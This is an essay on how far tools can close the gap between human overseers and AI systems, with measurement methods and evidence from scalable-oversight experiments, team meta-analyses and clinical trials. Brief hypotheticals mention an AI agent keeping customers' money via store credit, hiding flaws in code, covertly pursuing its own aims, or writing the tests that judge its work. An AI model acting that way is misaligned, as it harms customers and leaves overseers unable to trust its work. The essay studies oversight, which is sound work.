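# Which parts of the human–AI gap tools can close for an overseer, and which they cannot

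## What an overseer lacks, and what tools might supply

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when something is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate effort to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task, and they judge its success by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. An *overseer* is a person who must decide whether an AI system's output or conduct is acceptable, such as a radiologist who checks a machine's reading of a scan or a programmer who reads code that an AI wrote.

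Overseers are often slower than the AI systems they check. They remember less, look fewer things up, and sometimes have worse judgment. A *tool* is anything that adds time, memory, search, calculation or argument to the overseer's own work, including another AI. How far tools can close the gap depends on what the overseer lacks.

### A reviewer and a long change

Software companies have faced a version of this problem for years. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the program. Suppose an AI agent (a language model that carries out many steps on its own) submits a pull request to fix how a shop's billing system issues refunds. The request changes forty files, and the reviewer has an hour to read it.

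An overseer runs out of time before anything else. *Throughput* is the number of cases an overseer can examine in a given period, and long changes reduce it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites earlier findings that large changes make reviewers worse at detecting defects and that hurried reviewers are more likely to miss them. Agents also submit more changes. The load per reviewer doubled at one company, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) attributes most of the increase to approvals without comment.

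A reviewer who has time to read every file may still, by the thirtieth, have forgotten the rounding rule in the third. *Memory* is how much relevant material the overseer can hold or consult while deciding, and more time does not automatically increase it. The reviewer's load depends on how a change is scattered across files as well as on its length, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Someone who supervises the agent while it works must also keep track of its goals, multi-step plan, current state and earlier actions, according to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), who argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that present interfaces do not support that load.

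The overseer would also have to find some things out. She may not know whether the new function for calculating tax on a refund duplicates one elsewhere in the program, or whether some sequence of partial refunds pays a customer back more than the customer spent. She can answer the first question by looking through sources and the second by working through possibilities by calculation. *Search* covers both, and software can do a good deal of each.

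Even with an afternoon to review an agent's change to the refund code, a summary of every file, a list of duplicated functions, and a proof that no sequence of refunds overpays, an overseer still has to decide whether the change is acceptable. If the agent has chosen to refund customers in store credit when their card has expired, she has to decide whether that is a sensible default or a way of keeping people's money. She also has to decide whether the agent fixed the fault the company wanted fixed. *Judgment* is what remains to decide once the relevant material is at hand and the calculations are done.

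Reviewers report that their work is moving in this direction. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Among the 322 who answered questions about how AI-assisted coding had changed their reviewing, 71% said it had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. About 56% said they now spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem. These self-reports indicate where reviewers spend their effort, but not where the mistakes are.

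### The gap and what lies in it

The *capability gap* is the difference in accuracy, on a stated task, between the unaided overseer and a stated reference, which may be the AI or a qualified expert. If the billing reviewer, working alone, gives the right verdict on 60 changes out of 100 and a senior engineer gives it on 90, the gap is 30 percentage points. If the reference is instead an AI that gets 75 right, the gap is 15 points. Because the gap depends on the task and the reference, there is no general gap between humans and AI, and a figure without both means very little.

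Some of those 30 points come from a lack of throughput, memory or search, and the rest from a lack of judgment, though the boundaries are not sharp. Because we treat judgment as whatever remains after everything else has been supplied, we also count anything the tools failed to supply as judgment. A reviewer who approves a faulty rounding rule because she didn't know that the Japanese yen has no smaller unit in everyday use lacked a fact, but to her manager it will look like bad judgment. Judgment itself also includes at least three separate abilities.

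*Weighing evidence* is deciding how much a finding should count. For example, if all forty tests pass but the agent wrote thirty of them, the overseer must decide how reassuring the result is. Searching for more facts may help, but it won't settle the question.

*Knowing when to trust a tool* is a separate skill, which the overseer needs only because she uses tools. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such shortcuts save time and are often right, and the skill is noticing when they are wrong.

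*Deciding what matters*, the store-credit question, is about goals. A person can get it wrong only relative to what the company or its customers want, or what the law requires. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between setting preferences and being competent to verify output, and they suspect that only verification decays without practice. If so, training could help with weighing and trusting but do little for choosing goals, which requires someone with the authority to choose.

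Adding a tool changes the overseer's task as well as her resources, and three terms describe what can then happen.

*Over-reliance* is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong and the person would have done better unaided. A reviewer who would have missed the fault anyway is therefore not over-relying. Margondai and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when they received incorrect suggestions they believed came from an AI. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

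A human–AI team achieves *complementarity* when it does better than either would alone. If the person is right on 80 cases in 100 and the AI on 90, the team must get more than 90 right. A team that gets 86 right does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Gaube and colleagues call much the same thing synergy and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight, above catching errors and taking over when the system fails.

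*Routing* means using a rule to choose, case by case, between the human's answer and the AI's. The billing company might let an AI approve changes to page layout and send anything that moves money to a person. A good rule can produce complementarity even if the human and the AI never discuss a case. But someone has to know beforehand which kinds of case each gets right, and that knowledge is often missing.

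### Three views of how much tools can do

Researchers disagree about how much of the gap is a shortage of resources. Three positions recur, and they imply different results when a reviewer gets help.

On the optimistic view, an overseer mostly lacks resources, so AI assistance can extend human judgment very far. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base this view on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Where evaluation is also too hard, they propose training assistants to help with parts of it. To judge a novel written by an AI, for example, the user could have one assistant summarize the plot, another check the grammar, and another trace how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and delegating them lets the user evaluate the book at a higher level.

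*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) similarly builds on division of labor. A person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of an AI answer them, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns to imitate the whole team, so the next round starts with better helpers. The person never has to read the whole hundred-page design document, because each subquestion can concern a small part of it.

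*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes the most ambitious proposal. In a *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The hypothesis is that under the best play this yields honest information far beyond the judge's own capabilities. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many primes there are below some enormous number. One debater states a total for the whole range and a count for the lower half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent points to that half. The first debater then splits it again, and so on, until the dispute has shrunk to a single number. The judge, who would never have had time to count all the primes, only has to add, subtract and test that one number for primality, which a patient student could do.

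The prime-counting case is a clean example because it requires no judgment, unlike the store-credit question. Christiano and colleagues consider a comparison of two designs for a city's transit system, with subquestions about cost, usefulness and risk. Combining the answers takes value judgments about how to compare benefits and which risks to accept. They hope that the AI will learn these from the person along with everything else, but their experiments could not test that hope because they used five artificial computing problems and a hand-written program in place of the human. Irving and colleagues worry that judges may favor what they already believe, and suggest that debate works only with judges above some threshold of ability. Whether people are above it has to be tested by experiment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports one such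 test, in which human judges went from 41.3% correct on their prior beliefs to 57.6% after a debate, and so were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

Jan Leike has since given the fullest defense of the underlying assumption, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). His strongest example is academic review. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, since two committees can share a prejudice. Leike also names exceptions, one of which is close to our reviewer's situation. If she suspects that the code is malicious and doesn't dare run it, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

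The second position is that hard judgment calls remain however the work is divided. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues this for AI safety research, where many tasks have no clear criteria of success and human judgment of them is systematically flawed. Suppose a team divides up the question of whether a new AI system is covertly pursuing aims of its own. One of the smaller questions will be something like how relevant an experiment on a different model is to this system. No calculation can answer that, and a mistake there can invalidate every safety assessment that cites the experiment. Geoffrey Irving, who led the 2018 work on debate, is a co-author, so the paper is partly a proponent's own account of what remains unsolved.

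The two camps are closer than they first appear. Bowkis and colleagues concede that dividing a task is useful so long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. The extent to which this holds is the main point in dispute, and they call it an open question. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team made little progress on hard tasks of this kind in 2025. He remains optimistic, partly because decisions that depend on research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time. I think this supports his optimism less than he needs, because a bad decision can spoil a year's work even if it took only ten minutes to make.

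The third position comes from research on statistical prediction, which compares experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas. It holds that human judgment is often the weakest part of the arrangement and that organizations should use it sparingly. On this view, better summaries may be wasted if the billing reviewer still makes the decision herself, and a fixed rule that combined the same facts might do better. Margondai and colleagues similarly find that unstructured human review tends to make results worse when an AI system already outperforms the person on a task with checkable answers. They would keep people for specifying the work, handling exceptions, evaluating with well-maintained expertise and bearing responsibility. Most of the experiments behind that conclusion used simple classifiers that predate today's models. The position is also strongest where outcomes eventually become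 known, because only then can anyone show that the formula beat the expert. And someone still has to decide what a formula for approving refund code should count as a good refund.

The three positions imply different results for the reviewer. If the gap is mostly resources, her accuracy should rise toward the senior engineer's as she gets more tools. If some hard judgment calls remain even with tools, her accuracy should rise and then level off. If her judgment is the weak part, the best results should come from reducing the set of cases in which she makes the final decision. Each prediction could be true of different tasks.

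### Why the split matters in practice

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. This gap is broader than the capability gap, because it remains if a perfectly able reviewer is never asked to review. The paper divides the capacity for oversight into understanding, which includes expertise, and resources, such as staff and monitoring tools. More of one does not make up for a lack of the other, so an organization that knows only that its reviewers miss faults does not know what to spend money on.

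If the billing company's reviewer catches the faults when she has three more hours, the company needs more reviewers or shorter changes. If she catches them once a program has listed the duplicated functions, it should buy the program. If she has the time and the material and still approves bad changes, while a senior engineer with the same material rejects them, the company must train her or hire people like the engineer. If the engineer fails too, nothing it can currently buy will fix the problem, and it can only limit what the agent may do, for instance by barring it from the code that moves money.

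The survey by Newman and colleagues gives some reason for caution about buying AI review tools. Developers who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume, but this is a correlation, and the most overloaded teams may have been the first to adopt the tools. Still, the measures that developers rated most helpful were largely organizational: supporting review, writing down unstated knowledge about the program so that AI tools could use it, and making authors do more checking before they submit.

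Governments face the same choice when they set rules. Chan and colleagues mention rules that would require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research and development. Such a rule would do some good if too few people are checking the work. It would do much less if the people checking cannot tell good work from bad, and limits on what the systems may do without permission would then work better.

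## How to measure the gap and the share a tool closes

To find out what its reviewer lacks, the billing company has to test her with and without each kind of help. The test needs a task with an *answer key*, a set of correct answers that the experimenters know and the overseer does not. Engineers could build the task from old changes to the refund code, mixing some whose faults were found later with others that ran for years without trouble.

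An inaccurate answer key distorts the measurements that depend on it. If 5 of its 100 verdicts are wrong, a perfect reviewer scores 95. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) assembled tests of this kind from existing datasets and accepted only keys that were at least 90% accurate. It also required that a screening model score below 70%, because an AI that is almost always right leaves a human little to correct.

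The company then scores the reviewer alone, the AI alone, a senior engineer, and the reviewer with each tool, all on the same 100 changes. If the changes differed, an easier batch could make a tool look more helpful than it is. A reviewer can't judge the same change afresh twice, so the company needs several reviewers of similar skill. It should rotate them so that every change is judged under every condition and no reviewer sees the same change more than once. A cheaper option is to have each reviewer give a verdict before getting help and another afterwards, though the second verdict also benefits from a second look at the change.

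The company should also control for time. If a reviewer spends ten minutes without a summarizing program and twenty minutes with it, any improvement could come from the program, the extra time, or both. The company should therefore also test her for twenty minutes without the program. It should keep each verdict as well as the totals, because some of the calculations below depend on who was right about which change.

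### The share of the gap closed

The *share of the gap closed* is the assisted overseer's gain over the unaided overseer, divided by the whole gap:

share = (assisted − unaided) / (reference − unaided)

In the earlier example, the reviewer is right on 60 changes out of 100, the AI on 75 and the senior engineer on 90. If a program that summarizes each file raises the reviewer's score to 72, it closes 12 points of the 30-point gap with the engineer, or 40%, and 12 points of the 15-point gap with the AI, or 80%.

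Both figures are correct, but the reviewer still makes more mistakes than the AI she is supposed to check, even though 80% makes the problem sound nearly solved. The engineer is the better reference for deciding whether the review is good enough, and the AI for deciding whether the reviewer adds anything. This is because, when the AI is stronger than the unaided reviewer, a share above 100% against it means that the reviewer with her tool outperforms both the AI and herself without the tool. At 78 correct verdicts, for instance, the share would be 120% against the AI and 60% against the engineer.

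Machine-learning researchers use the same formula, which they call *performance gap recovered*, in experiments where a weak AI model supervises the training of a strong one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits it to Burns and colleagues, who defined it in 2023. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) had to leave the figure blank where the weak model scored higher than the reference, in one case by 89.4% to 89.1%. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in the ratio between weak models were not very informative, and used accuracy instead.

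The ratio is also unreliable when the gap is small. On a test of 100 changes, a reviewer whose true accuracy is 60% will score below 55% or above 65% about a quarter of the time by chance. If the gap is three points, dividing by it can produce almost any share. A report should always give the raw scores beside the share.

### Opportunity, risk and the ceiling

The totals say nothing about whether the reviewer and the AI fail on the same changes. Suppose the 100 verdicts fall out like this:

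| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Reviewer wrong | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The *opportunity* is the share of cases in which the human is right and the AI wrong, here 10%. Shi and colleagues call the opposite case, in which the human is wrong and the AI right, the *risk*. Here it is 25%. Someone who always picked the correct answer whenever either of them had it would get all the changes the AI gets right plus the ten that only the reviewer gets right:

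ceiling = AI's accuracy + opportunity = 75 + 10 = 85

The gain over the better of the two is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here ten points. Both are wrong on the remaining 15 changes, so choosing between their answers cannot help there. This ceiling applies only to choosing between answers the two already have. A reviewer who works through a change with the AI might reach a correct verdict that neither had at the start.

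The same two totals could have come with very different ceilings. If the AI had also been right on every change the reviewer got right, the opportunity would have been zero and the ceiling 75. If the reviewer and the AI had never been wrong on the same change, the ceiling would have been 100. In recent tests the opportunity has been modest, at 12.7% of items for Shi and colleagues and 8.9% in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026).

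Only a perfect routing rule would reach the ceiling. Real rules capture some of the risk along with the opportunity, so a rule helps only if it captures more opportunity than risk. Suppose the company sends the 20 changes that move money to the reviewer and lets the AI decide the rest. If she corrects six of the AI's errors among those 20 but overturns four correct verdicts, the combination scores 75 + 6 − 4 = 77.

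A tool can raise the reviewer's score while lowering the best score she and the AI could reach together. Suppose the same AI that judges the changes also writes the summaries. With them, she gets 68 of the AI's 75 correct cases right, up from 50, but only 4 of the 25 it gets wrong, down from 10. Her score rises to 72 and the share closed against the AI is still 80%, but the ceiling drops from 85 to 79. If the company hired her to catch the AI's mistakes, the summaries have made her worse at her job.

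### Why the shares of separate tools do not add up

When tools affect each other, testing each one alone and adding up their shares gives the wrong total. Suppose extra time alone adds 5 points to the reviewer's 60, a search program alone adds 5, and both together add 20. The search program turns up more than she can read in an hour, and extra time helps little when she doesn't know where to look. Measured against the engineer, each tool alone closes 17% of the gap, but the two together close 67%.

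The credit each tool gets then depends on the order in which the company adds them. Whichever of time and search comes first gets 5 points, and the other gets 15. Someone who sells search programs and someone who wants more reviewers could each run an honest experiment, adding their own remedy second, and report that it produced three quarters of the gain.

One remedy is to average each tool's gain over all the orders in which the tools can be added. Time adds 5 points in one order and 15 in the other, so its average is 10. Search also averages 10. The averages always add up to the joint gain. Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. It also works when tools duplicate each other, so if two summarizing programs add 10 points each alone but only 12 together, each gets 6.

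To calculate the average, the company must test every combination of tools, which means four conditions for two tools, counting the one with no tools, and 32 for five. The average is also the wrong figure for many purchases. A company that has already given its reviewers more time should expect 15 points from the search program, and one that can afford only a single remedy should expect 5.

With both tools, the reviewer reaches 80, ten points below the engineer. Those ten points are a first estimate of how much of the gap is due to judgment, and the estimate is probably high.

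### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test the oversight of AI, which she called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which an AI is more capable than ordinary people but less reliable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the AI without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training would try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical book. They would be in the same position as anyone supervising a system that knows more than they do, except that experts could tell them afterwards whether they had succeeded.

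Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, made the first attempt, in a simplified form. An existing answer key stood in for the experts, and the participants could only chat with the model, whereas Cotra's proposal also let them retrain it. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a collection that runs from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with a limit of five minutes, so that nobody could read the whole story. Their average scores, in percent, give these shares:

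| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |
| Share closed, against best model | 217% | 154% |
| Share closed, against experts | 55% | 63% |

On MMLU, people alone tie with the model when it is questioned directly, so by that reference there is no gap and the share is undefined. If the reference is instead the model's score with the better prompting method, the share is 217%. The expert figures are also rough, since the one for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score. But on both tasks, people with the model clearly beat both people alone and the model alone, a result called complementarity.

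The experiment had only five participants per task and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues dropped the strongest participant from each task because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, and these two had outscored the model unaided. Keeping them would have raised the unaided averages by about five points on MMLU and eight on QuALITY. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer does, although their accuracy hardly improved as they went along. The assisted and unaided conditions also used different questions.

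Access to the model also raised people's confidence on MMLU, from 54% to 80%. The participants' pooled vote was right 81% of the time when its confidence was 99%, the highest the scale allowed.

### Where the 2022 gains came from

Bowman and colleagues thought their participants' questioning methods had helped. People asked for single facts before asking for the answer, and restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, went back to the transcripts and found that on MMLU, longer questioning went with worse results. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when wrong. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

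A simpler explanation is that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. As an invented example, suppose a person knows 40 answers out of 100 and guesses among four options on the other 60, for an expected total of 55. The model gets 57 right, 22 of them among the 40 the person knows and 35 among the rest. If the person answers the familiar questions and copies the model on the others, the pair scores 75. Those totals are very close to the real ones, even though the person in the example never checks the model's claims. Once a model also knows the 40 answers, the person's help no longer raises the score.

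The transcripts cannot settle the matter, because hard questions would produce both long conversations and wrong answers however well people questioned the model. The explanation also doesn't cover QuALITY, where conversation length made no difference. Participants there had not read the story, so they had few answers of their own to fall back on. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter conference version of the paper, points out that the strategy would have been useless on that task. Some of the 2022 gain must have had another source, perhaps participants asking the model for quotations and looking them up in the text.

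### Two tests against simple acceptance

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people's own knowledge could contribute little. They gave 192 people recruited online four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had recorded the AI's answers beforehand, and exactly three of the four answers for each person were right. Each participant answered alone, talked to the AI (a version of GPT-3.5) for as long as they liked, and answered again.

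Conversation with the AI raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%. The AI alone scored 75%, so by the formula, conversation closed 80% of the gap. Participants would still have done better to copy the AI's answers without reading its reasoning, and a study that compared only their scores before and after would have missed this. Any test of an oversight method needs this comparison with simple deference, which takes no effort and improves whenever the AI does.

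The individual answers explain the four-point loss. The AI had been wrong on one question per person, 192 in all, and participants answered 72 of these correctly. In 20 of the 72, the AI had switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 40, participants had noticed contradictions in what the AI said or worked out the answer from what it told them, so questioning exposed roughly a fifth of the 192 errors. But participants also gave wrong answers to about 100 questions that the AI had answered correctly.

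Half the participants also read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers before the conversation. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference too small to count as an overall benefit. They did better than the others on the questions the AI had got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis, so the result should be tested in further work.

Their second study gave people far better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about twenty minutes of web research per question. They first saw a written answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of research questions, written by the same model, that might help them check its answer. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%, so neither beat the AI.

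The list may have been poor. Experts examined the cases in which the AI was wrong and judged only 39% of its suggested questions likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer. In the first wave of 67 people, the group with the list did slightly worse. That difference disappeared in a second wave of 39 people, who could earn $15 for each correct answer and had somewhat different instructions.

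More troubling, after twenty minutes of looking for evidence, people had grown more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI."

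Some of that confidence was reasonable. If a source is right three times in four and an honest search turns up nothing against it, a person should trust it a little more. Participants also moved less toward the AI's answer when it was wrong, so their research was of some use. And the questions may have been hard enough to mislead anyone who researched them, even without seeing an AI's answer first. To separate bias from difficulty, an experiment would have to give the same questions and the same web access to a large group that never saw the AI's answer.

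Recchia and colleagues had such a group, but it had only ten people, and they were not randomly assigned. The ten used web search but no AI and averaged 73%, the same as the people with the most help. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, and another two scored 50% and 58%.

Both studies used models from 2023, questions with only two possible answers, and simple kinds of help, so they are weak evidence about what a better method might achieve with a current model. They provide a much stronger reason to include deference in the comparison, and that reason does not depend on the model's age.

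### Comparisons that mislead

Many experiments on debate between AIs compare it with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. The usual version assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. This gives researchers equal numbers of honest and dishonest cases, but it also means that a judge who always trusts the consultant scores 50%. Debate judges who score 70% beat that by 20 points. But if the consultant could argue for the answer it thought correct, and was right 75% of the time, a judge who always trusted it would do better than the debate judges. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten a leading model that chose its own side.

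Unequal access to search can distort a comparison just as badly. The ten people with web search and no AI scored 73%, so the AI's answer seems to have added about a point for the freelancers, who had both. If the only comparison had been with people who could look nothing up, and they had scored around 55% as in the first study, the AI would have appeared to add almost twenty points. Bowman and colleagues made this kind of comparison, since their unaided participants could not use the web. Their result shows how much the model helped people without web access, but not how much it would help someone with a search engine.

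The bias can also be in the other direction. On two of their datasets, Shi and colleagues gave raters an AI assistant that could not search, then compared the raters with an AI that could. The raters' failure to match that AI is therefore weak evidence about their judgment.

Two simpler errors nearly misled the same team. On one dataset, they collected about seven answers per question from unaided people and about three from assisted people, then took a vote within each group. Votes are more accurate in larger groups, so assistance appeared to make people less accurate. On another dataset, their software discarded 26% of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded almost none from one of the assisted groups, whose interface allowed only the right format. This difference in discarded answers accounted for most of that group's apparent advantage.

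## What studies of human–AI teams find on average

Before the billing company tests a particular tool, it can look at how people with AI help have done elsewhere. A good place to start is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment scored the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

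Some of the experiments measured accuracy and others error or quality, so the researchers could not average the 370 results directly. They converted each one to *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. If reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, meaning about two thirds of them fall within 10 points of the average, a g of 0.5 is a difference of five points. On this scale, teams scored 6.4 points higher than people alone (g = +0.64) but 2.3 points lower than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

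Results varied far more than chance would explain, so these averages are a poor forecast for any one team. Some of the variation depended on the task. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did slightly better than either partner (g = +0.19), though with only 34 results this gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work contains routine parts that a person can leave to the AI. But in most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then settled the final answer.

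Later evidence on creation tasks is mixed. *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes an experiment on ads for beauty products. Ads made entirely by AI did best, and ads that people made and AI then edited did worse than ads that people made alone. The researchers did not test having people edit the AI's ads.

The results also depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the team beat both (g = +0.46). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research group tested three tasks using the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy, and two of the tasks show this difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds from photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%.

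Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. Stubbornness may contribute too. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. If that person ignores the AI entirely, the team does worse than its better member only when the AI is stronger, and then by the whole gap between them. This would be true even if people were equally good at spotting the AI's mistakes whether or not it was stronger.

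Accepting or rejecting an AI's work is a decision, and the AI is often better at the task than its overseer. The overseer is then likely to score higher than she would alone but lower than the AI. The hotel reviewers closed 78% of their gap with the AI, much like the participants in the 2025 experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Having the AI explain its answers or state its confidence, which many designers hope will improve such teams, made no significant difference in the meta-analysis. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) replies that most of the experiments gave people no way to learn when to trust an explanation. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers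 behind the meta-analysis included conditions with such feedback.

Berger and colleagues split the results by whether teams received feedback. Teams without feedback had a g of −0.17 against the better partner, and teams with feedback had +0.12. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. This makes sense, because people can learn which kinds of explanation accompany right answers only if they find out which answers were right. But the +0.30 is based on 24 results, and its uncertainty interval includes zero.

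None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the factors recorded in the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the effect did not change. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Participants in the 2022 sandwiching experiment had such feedback and hardly improved, which is some evidence against a quick benefit.

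Most overseers work without such feedback. The billing company may discover months later that its reviewer approved a faulty change, but it will rarely find out that she rejected a good one. Unless the company builds feedback into the job, the more pessimistic figures are the better guide to how she will perform.

### Physicians with language models

Most experiments in the meta-analysis predate today's language models. Some of the most careful trials of people working with these models have since come from medicine. In an early one, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis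 and the next steps.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so access to it closed only about a ninth of the gap. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts may explain this, since they had refined their own over several attempts while the physicians had to improvise.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring but made the tool easier to use well. Seventy physicians pasted each case into a customized GPT-4, which gave its own analysis and could point out where it agreed and disagreed with theirs. Physicians scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion. Those who answered first and then consulted the AI reached 82%, and those who saw the AI's opinion first reached 85%. The AI alone scored 87% according to the results section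 and 90% according to the abstract.

Physicians gained seven to ten points with the better tool, compared with two in the study by Goh and colleagues, which suggests that the earlier physicians lacked a good way of using the model. But the physicians who used the better tool still did no better than the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of treatment decisions, gave 92 physicians five cases. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), those with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than those without it, but they also did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

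Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyze each case before considering the physician's answer, but they noticed from the transcripts that the answer seemed to influence the AI's second opinion anyway. This matters because, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues, a second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons.

The results are better when doctors look for something in an image. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish breast screening trial with almost 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard two readings per scan, and their reading workload fell by 44%. In a trial of 685 colonoscopies, doctors found a precancerous growth in 55% of patients when software marked suspicious spots, compared with 40% without it. Such tools may work well because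 a doctor can examine a marked spot quickly. Both trials compared doctors using AI with standard practice, so they do not show whether the doctors added anything to what the AI could have done alone.

### Trials in working clinics

In a clinic, health workers have to ask for the facts that a written case would already contain. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, uses a program called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes during the visit and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits there. Physicians who evaluated a set of these visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the program.

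*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial in 16 of the clinics, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. The program ran on GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). Experts again preferred the notes of clinicians who had the program, and more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was of fewer failures with the AI, with a range from 13 fewer per 1,000 patients to one more. Failures were so rare in both groups that the trial could not have detected a small benefit.

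The trial also shows how clinicians treated the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the program's most serious alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered 72% of those choices unjustified. Most of the advice was sound, so the usual mistake was probably following too little of it.

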